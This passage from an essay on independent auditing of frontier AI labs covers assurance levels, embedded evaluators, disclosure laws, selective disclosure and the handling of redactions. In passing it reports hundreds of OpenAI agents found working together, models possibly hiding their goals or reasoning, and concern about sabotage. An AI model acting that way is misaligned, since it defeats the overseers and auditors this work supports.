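A level 1 auditor mostly trusts what the company says about things the auditor can't test. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They thought that, with large investments, level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4, which could support an arms-control treaty on AI between the United States and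 China, late that year. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote audits, which is a reason to examine the proposed standards closely, but the distinctions between levels are still useful.

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR had much of the access of level 2, but only for one subject. METR now groups the information an assessor should receive under three questions about internal AI development. To judge alignment, the assessor needs evidence about the company's internal incidents and about whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. To judge control, the assessor needs evidence about whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. To judge how much automation is speeding up the company's progress, the assessor needs internal data on research.

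METR also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face investigation fell short of this because, as Charnock and colleagues note, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

Charnock and colleagues turn such demands into contract terms. Under these terms, evaluators would see whatever employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and the company would give a reason whenever it refused a request. The evaluators would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could delete sensitive facts from the report, but it couldn't delete facts just because they were unwelcome, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion mattered to the conclusions. A senior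 employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious problems would go to the board, and the worst would go to a government body if nobody fixed them.

That last step matters for a government without its own inspectors, because if the contract leaves it out, private evaluators could know about a danger that officials don't. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may have little effect if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, which would at least make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result.

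Others doubt that anyone can verify much yet. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't yet rely on an expert's private judgement about loss-of-control risk because the field has no settled methods. She would rather make the evidence public so that more people can work out what it means. This is a strong argument for publishing incident records and test results, but a weaker one for publishing material that would help attackers or rivals. Anthropic's stated reason for its deletions from METR's November assessment was that the material would help rivals.

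### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report to the state. It applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

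Keeping the summaries confidential protects trade secrets but prevents the public from reading them. Because the company writes the summaries and the law doesn't let the emergency office test the models, the office can learn that a company considers its internal risk low, but not whether the company is right. A false statement would at least break the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, goes beyond reports by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of whether they comply. An annual audit may be too slow to keep up with facts about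 models. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a company could launch three models between audits.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of these governments. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. These powers do not extend to placing a permanent inspector in a developer's offices.

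Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it helps a developer show that it meets the AI Act's mandatory duties. Signatories agree to report to the EU's AI Office on their riskiest models and, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. Gomez and colleagues point out a less noticed commitment to make someone responsible for assuring the company's board that its risk management works.

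| Measure | Duty or promise | Access it provides | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Duty | Regular reports and incident reports | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Duty | Incident reports | State officials |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Duty | Annual audit of compliance | Private auditors |
| EU AI Act | Duty | Documents on request, model testing | European Commission |
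| EU Code of Practice | Promise that supports a duty | Reports, outside testing | AI Office, independent evaluators |
| US and UK testing agreements | Promise | Model testing, often before release | CAISI and AISI |
| White House Accord | Promise | Terms set by each company and its auditor | Outside auditors or evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Promise | Up to employee-like access | Private assessors |

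### What companies have promised

Government testing before release began as voluntary and largely still is. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute that is now CAISI access to major new models before and after release. AISI also tests models by agreement with their developers, and in 2026 the US government previewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such tests can give officials time to prepare for what a model can do. But a company that dislikes the terms can stop taking part, and the public learns little from a preview unless officials publish what they tested and which safeguards were on.

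The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before part of the audits' scope is settled.

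Two of the six had started earlier. On 15 October Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and said it was also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some deletions from what they publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research, and presented them as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI and Mowshowitz could both be right, since the Accord calls for less than Altman promised. Hiring an outside auditor can mean anything from giving it a few weeks of access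 through an interface to hosting a permanent on-site team, so a government checking the December deadline should ask each company which assurance level its auditor can reach.

A government should also ask who receives the full report, because an auditor's access doesn't automatically give officials any. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards and, in some cases, regulators should get the complete version while the public gets a summary. Without a requirement to share the full report with regulators, a government could have auditors in every leading company and still learn no more than the public does.

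### How a government could misuse its access

Officials may want access for reasons unrelated to safety. An intelligence agency that sees a powerful hacking model early could use it against other countries, or keep quiet about the software flaws it finds. The NSA's double role in cryptography, both protecting codes and breaking them, raises the same problem. A government can also be both a company's customer and its regulator, and might use an inspector's findings to pressure a company that has refused it something else.

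The danger grows with the depth of access. A tester who works through an interface sees only the model's answers to their own questions. An inspector with an employee's permissions might be able to read what millions of users, including journalists and the government's political opponents, have told the model. Few safety questions require that much access, and the NNSA's work on Anthropic's nuclear classifier did not.

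A law on access could make that separation the rule by giving inspections to a technical body with no role in spying or policing, limiting the use of its findings to safety, and requiring a court order for anything that identifies a user. The body could also record every request it makes for judges or legislators to inspect. Companies would then have less reason to refuse access. These safeguards wouldn't help much in a country whose courts and legislature can't restrain the government. There, private assessors who publish their findings may be a better choice than state inspectors, even if they have less authority.

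## Weighing private evidence and reporting it to people who cannot see it

Once they have access, government inspectors and private assessors both have to judge how much weight to give the private evidence, then explain their conclusions to people who can't check that evidence. Either step can go wrong even when the company is honest and every document is genuine.

### The pull of a secret label

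People tend to rate information more highly when they believe it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested this in three experiments on US foreign policy (*The Secrecy Heuristic*, 2014). In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

The other two experiments, described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, used real government documents. Two policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to present as formerly classified and which as always public. Most participants thought the supposedly classified paper was more accurate and better reasoned, whichever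 one it was.

In the last experiment, participants read a National Security Council memo from 1978 about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it more useful, important and accurate than those who believed it had always been public. They also thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it. When an official cites classified evidence for restricting an AI model, people may therefore trust that evidence more than they would if it were public.

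The tendency is somewhat reasonable. Governments classify some things because they matter, so a reader can learn a little from the label on a document they haven't seen. But these participants could read the text. At an AI company, a confidential label is an even poorer guide to accuracy, because the company may use it to protect a training method from rivals and may also apply it to a badly designed staff survey.

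Slightly exaggerating the strength of private evidence can change a decision. For example, an assessor might think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then read a private memo that is twice as likely to exist if the model is dangerous as if it is not. The assessor should raise the probability to 33%. If the assessor treats the memo as four times as likely because it is labeled private, the probability rises to 50%.

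Reviewers who handle confidential files every week may be less impressed by them than the participants were. Pedersen and Jansen (2019), in *Seduced by Secrecy – Perplexed by Complexity*, studied how secret and open sources affect both the credibility of intelligence and analysts' confidence in their conclusions. An assessor may be right to believe a document and still be too sure of what follows from it. As a simple precaution, a colleague can remove the confidentiality markings and mix the private documents with public ones before the assessor rates them, though the assessor will sometimes guess which are which.

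### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA for decades, doubted that analysts' main problem was a lack of information. His chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes an experiment with eight experienced horse-racing handicappers, people who predict the results of races. Each chose the 5 facts they would most want about a horse, then the 10, 20 and 40, from a list of 88 that included the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry.

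The handicappers predicted the results of 40 real races from which the experimenter had removed the names. They predicted each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts per horse, and stated their confidence each time. Average accuracy stayed the same. ASPI, an Australian defence think tank, reports that it was between 15% and 20% with the smaller amounts of information. As they learned more, three handicappers became less accurate, two became more accurate, and three did not change. All eight became steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy when they had five facts, but they were overconfident when they had more.

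Heuer found the same pattern in a study of 32 psychologists, who read a man's case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about his personality after each part. Their confidence rose strongly, but their accuracy hardly improved. In a study of medical diagnosis, students who said they collected information thoroughly were less accurate than average. Forming explicit hypotheses early seemed to improve the search.

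An assessor with access to a company's files could easily make the same mistake. A hundred more transcripts of a model behaving well will make a safety claim feel more solid, even if they test nothing the first hundred didn't.

The racing study doesn't show that access is useless, because the handicappers chose the five most useful facts first, and whatever they received later was bound to matter less. An outsider who studies an AI company starts with whatever the company has published, and the most useful fact may be unpublished. Heuer himself warned against taking the findings at face value, because new information sometimes improves a judgement.

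He thought new information helped most when it corrected the value of an important variable or changed which variables the analyst considered important. Most of what analysts read only added detail about things they had already considered, which made little difference. A corrected count of safety incidents in an AI company's files might change an important value. The discovery that hundreds of OpenAI's agents were working together changed what investigators thought they needed to study.

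Heuer also distinguished questions that depend mainly on data from questions that depend mainly on how the analyst interprets it. An analyst judging whether a military division is ready for combat can follow well-established rules, so better data should produce a better answer. Whether a company followed its own release rules is a similar question. There is no agreed way to combine the evidence on whether a model has hidden goals, and an assessor who reads every file may simply become more attached to a mistaken theory.

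### What a company's silence means

Private evidence can also mislead through selective disclosure, where the company decides which parts of the evidence to show. A company that ran ten tests can mislead outsiders without lying by sharing only the seven reassuring results.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a sceptical buyer can overcome this problem by treating silence as bad news. Milgrom's 2008 survey, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, covers persuasion games, in which sellers use verifiable information to influence what buyers do. The same reasoning applies to an AI company and a regulator.

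Suppose a private test puts a model's probability of causing serious harm at 1%, 5% or 9%, with each result equally likely. The company can show the regulator the result or say nothing, but it can't fake the result. If the regulator at first treats silence as uninformative, it will assume that every silent company's model has the average risk, 5%.

| Results that companies still keep quiet about | Regulator's estimate for a silent company | Who now gains by disclosing |
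|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5% and 9% | 5% | A company with a 1% result |
| 5% and 9% | 7% | A company with a 5% result |
| 9% | 9% | Nobody |

A company with a 1% result discloses it, because the regulator would otherwise assume its risk was 5%. The regulator then infers that the companies still silent have worse results and raises its estimate for them to 7%. A company with a 5% result now prefers to disclose too. Only the companies with the worst result stay silent, so the regulator can infer their result without seeing it. Economists call this unravelling.

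The argument also applies to statements that are true but vague. A sceptical reader should assume the worst figure that a statement allows, because a company with a better figure would have given it. Such a reader would have taken Anthropic's public claim that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two to mean just under two, which was Anthropic's private estimate.

Unravelling depends on several conditions, including that disclosure has no downside for the company. If disclosing a good result would also reveal a trade secret, the company may withhold both. The regulator must also know that the company has a result to disclose.

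If outsiders don't know what the company knows, a company with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. Suppose half of companies haven't run it and can't prove that they haven't. The untested models have an average risk of 5%. Companies with a 1% or 5% result still disclose, so the silent group consists of the untested companies and those with a 9% result:

(1/2 × 5% + 1/6 × 9%) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 6%

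A regulator that blocks any model with a risk above 7% would block a silent company's model if it knew the company had run the test. If it didn't know whether the company had tested, it would allow the model, even though one in four silent companies has a 9% result. A company that expects a bad result therefore has a reason not to test, or at least not to tell anyone that it tested.

Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, reaches a more hopeful result in a model where the company learns in secret and can misreport its findings only to a limited extent. The receiver is as sceptical as possible about the company's claims and learns everything the company has discovered, but still can't learn what the company chose not to investigate.

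In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game. Those with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants on the receiving end weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the people withholding information predicted these reactions accurately. Outsiders who judge AI companies seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what a company left out.

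A VoxEU column recommends that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI, a regulator could require each company to list every dangerous-capability test it has run and every standard test it has skipped, even if the results stay confidential. Outsiders would then know when to treat a company's silence about a test as bad news.

### Four ways to control information about risk

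Companies can influence evidence long before they decide what to disclose. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* identifies four kinds of practice that hinder risk management. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Practice | What the company influences | How it could look at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Which research happens, and how | The company never tests whether its model can hide its reasoning |
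| Information visibility | Who sees the results, inside and outside | Only two managers can read the incident log |
| Perceived credibility | How people interpret and trust the evidence | The company pays for studies that cast doubt on an unwelcome finding |
| Acknowledgement | Whether the company recognises the risk | Managers ask staff not to put their worries in writing |

The paper takes its precedents from the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. Tobacco companies hid data showing that their products were harmful, and made fraudulent safety claims for about fifty years, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). They also tried to influence the research, and the European Environment Agency has warned that other corporate interests do the same. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to charges that included failing to give US regulators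 safety data on a diabetes medicine. The chemical company DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay a $10.25 million penalty after the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of withholding information about PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings.

These cases show that companies can hide risks for a long time, but not how often AI companies do so. They are famous because lawsuits and investigations exposed them, so they are as unrepresentative as the famous intelligence failures. AI companies have also published some embarrassing findings about their own models. Still, an assessor should look for each of the four practices, because access helps with some of them much more than others. For example, access lets an assessor read a hidden log, but the records won't include the results of a test that nobody ran or a worry that nobody wrote down.

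A practice can also do harm without anyone intending it. For example, the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey limited what anyone could learn from it, whatever the intent.

Ezell and Bucknall discuss seven kinds of remedy, some of which work against each other. Limiting confidentiality protections would let outsiders see more of what a company writes down, but staff who expect their words to be read out in court may write less. That is a reason to consider another of the remedies, expanding legal privileges so that companies can investigate their own problems frankly. Mandatory experiments would cover the tests that companies would rather not run. The other four are better scientific oversight, changes to the rules on liability and immunity, risk assessments by outsiders, and protection for people who report risks.

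### Recording a judgement before and after access

An assessor who reads everything and then tries to recall which facts mattered will probably be wrong. Heuer describes a study in which stock market analysts predicted how 50 investments would perform and then explained how much weight they had given each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions was a more accurate description of their reasoning than their own explanations. He cites at least eight such studies, and in all of them the experts relied on fewer factors than they thought.

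A written record reduces this problem. Before opening any private file, the assessor writes down a conclusion based on public evidence, a probability, and the assumptions the conclusion most depends on. It also helps to predict what the private files will contain, because people easily believe afterwards that they expected whatever they found. The assessor dates the record and gives a copy to someone else.

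After seeing the private evidence, the assessor records the judgement again and lists the facts that changed it. In this invented example, the decision threshold is 5%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | | 4% |
| A private test finds no dangerous ability | 0.5 | 2% |
| A private log shows more incidents than expected | 3 | 5.9% |

The assessor can now tell the public that private evidence raised the estimate from 4% to about 6%, and that the incident log caused the whole increase. Someone who doubts the log can remove it and get an estimate of 2%. If the assessor had published only the final figure, readers wouldn't know that the decision depended on one hidden document. If the company later corrects the log, the assessor will know which conclusion to change.

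Assessors may anchor on their first judgement, especially if they have announced it. Keeping it private until the end makes it less embarrassing to change. A stronger check is to give a second team only the public evidence and compare the two teams' conclusions. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR at first restricted the private draft to a small group of its staff and shared it more widely later. During a period like that, colleagues who haven't seen the draft could judge the public version.

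US intelligence agencies already have standards for separating evidence from judgement. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, a directive on analysis requires reports to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and distinguish the underlying information from analysts' assumptions. An AI risk assessor can do the same by marking every important claim as public, private and checked, or private and taken on trust.

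METR partly did this in 2025 by trying to indicate wherever private evidence had informed a conclusion. For example, when it argued that Claude Opus 4 might be able to hide its goals, it disclosed that the argument rested partly on Anthropic's private answers. It also criticised Anthropic for leaving unclear which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

### Saying whether redactions matter

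Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to delete from the same pilot report, and the two used four criteria.

| Criterion | What METR had to judge | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the company deleted, and how much | Fairly small deletions of technical detail |
| Justification | Whether the company's stated reasons were sound | Yes, the details could aid misuse or help competitors |
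| Balance | Whether the company's interests outweighed the public's | Yes, since publishing would do little good or some harm |
| Materiality | Whether the deletions affected METR's disagreements with the report | Two deletions affected its assessment |

The deletions covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains models, how the models differ, and how far its internal research has progressed. Anthropic marked each deletion where it occurred. METR confirmed this publicly, so readers had some assurance that nothing else had been deleted.

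Anthropic framed the last criterion too narrowly, limiting it to whether deletions mattered to METR's disagreements. A hidden fact can matter just as much when the reviewer agrees. For example, METR accepted the company's claim about Opus 4.1 partly because of information readers couldn't see. METR instead reported the deletions that were material to its assessment as a whole, including the parts where it agreed.

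A redaction can be both justified and material, as METR thought these two were. The assessor should therefore report separately on whether a redaction is justified and whether it is material. Readers may reasonably disagree with the assessor about whether the company's interests outweigh the public's, since that is partly a question of values, but only someone who has read the deleted passage can say whether it affects the conclusion.

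When assessors remove evidence from a report, it is better to state which claim the evidence supports than to write only "Some details have been removed," which is almost useless to readers. For example, they can say that a deleted estimate of computing power supports the claim that the model is not much more capable than the last one. It is better still to add that without the estimate, their confidence in that claim would fall from 90% to 70%. This reveals very little to rivals and lets readers judge how much depends on trust.

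When evidence is withheld, fewer people can correct it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel* argues that governments lose chances to discover mistakes when they restrict who can read their analysis, even if it is unclassified. An assessor should therefore spend more time checking a withheld number than one that thousands of people can examine.

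### Terms that let a company control publication

Most assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see private evidence. METR's agreement with Anthropic for the 2025 review let Anthropic examine the text before publication. METR thought this reasonable because the material was so sensitive. Anthropic made no changes.

OpenAI had more control over what METR published about the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could block conclusions based on non-public information and its legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on facts that had become public. In both cases, METR had an informal understanding that the company would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR says that neither company's review led it to change its conclusions or tone.

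A company's right to block reports can matter even if the company never uses it. Readers who know that the company can stop unfavourable reports can't conclude much from not seeing any. A favourable report is as reliable as it would be without that right, provided the assessor wrote it without worrying about the company's reaction.

If the assessor worried that the report would be blocked, an endorsement is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a careful assessor would endorse 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. An endorsement then lowers the probability of danger to about 2.3%. If the assessor softens some criticism for fear of a blocked report and endorses 50% of dangerous models, an endorsement lowers it only to about 5.5%. A regulator with a 5% threshold would allow the model in the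 first case but not in the second. An outsider has no direct way to measure how much an assessor softened the criticism.

Better contract terms would reduce the doubt. The contract could limit the company's review to confidential details, set a deadline for that review, and let the assessor announce that the company had blocked a conclusion, even if the assessor couldn't say what the conclusion was. An informal understanding has some value between people who trust each other, but the public can't enforce it.

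### How much to trust an attestation

An attestation is an assessor's public statement about evidence that readers can't see. Its value depends on how often the assessor would make the same statement if the company's claim were false. METR has repeatedly published disagreements and corrections, so its attestations deserve more trust than a company's own summary. But METR can be mistaken and the company can mislead it, so evidence that anyone can check deserves more trust still.

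A second reviewer helps if the two can make different mistakes. If each would wrongly endorse 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, both would endorse only 4% of them. But both may be reading the same misleading file. Suppose the company's files would fool any reviewer for 10% of dangerous models, and the rest of each reviewer's errors are independent. Then both would endorse about 11%, so the second reviewer catches less than half of the first reviewer's mistakes.

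METR and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team each reviewed the company's pilot report. METR saw a draft of the internal review and read much of the same material, so the two reviews weren't fully independent. METR also had permission to discuss an early version of Opus 4 with Apollo Research, which had tested it. Apollo's tests were a better safeguard against misleading material than another review of that material would have been.

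Legal penalties deter deliberate lies more when the penalties are larger and the lies are more likely to be discovered. California's maximum penalty is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size, so investors' lawsuits or personal penalties for executives might deter it more. Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure. Severe penalties could also lead companies to give shorter and vaguer answers, unless the law requires them to answer specific questions.

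Employees can expose both lies and mistakes. METR asked Anthropic to share its checklist answers with its own staff, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. For METR's staff interviews, Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could privately contact both the volunteers and other employees. Access to the other employees was important because people with something awkward to report might not volunteer.

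METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report, and that it had received no reports of sabotage-related breaches of its safety framework. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company itself gave the answer, and an employee who feared for their job might have stayed silent. The answer would be more reassuring if the law protected staff from retaliation and let them speak directly to the assessor or a regulator.

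A training detail that would help a rival today may be of little use in two years, so a company could agree in advance to publish most redacted passages after a fixed period. The assessor could meanwhile publish a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code computed from its contents. When the company released the file, anyone could recompute the code to check that the file hadn't changed. Readers could then see whether the redactions were as unimportant as the assessor had attested, and decide how much to trust that assessor next time.
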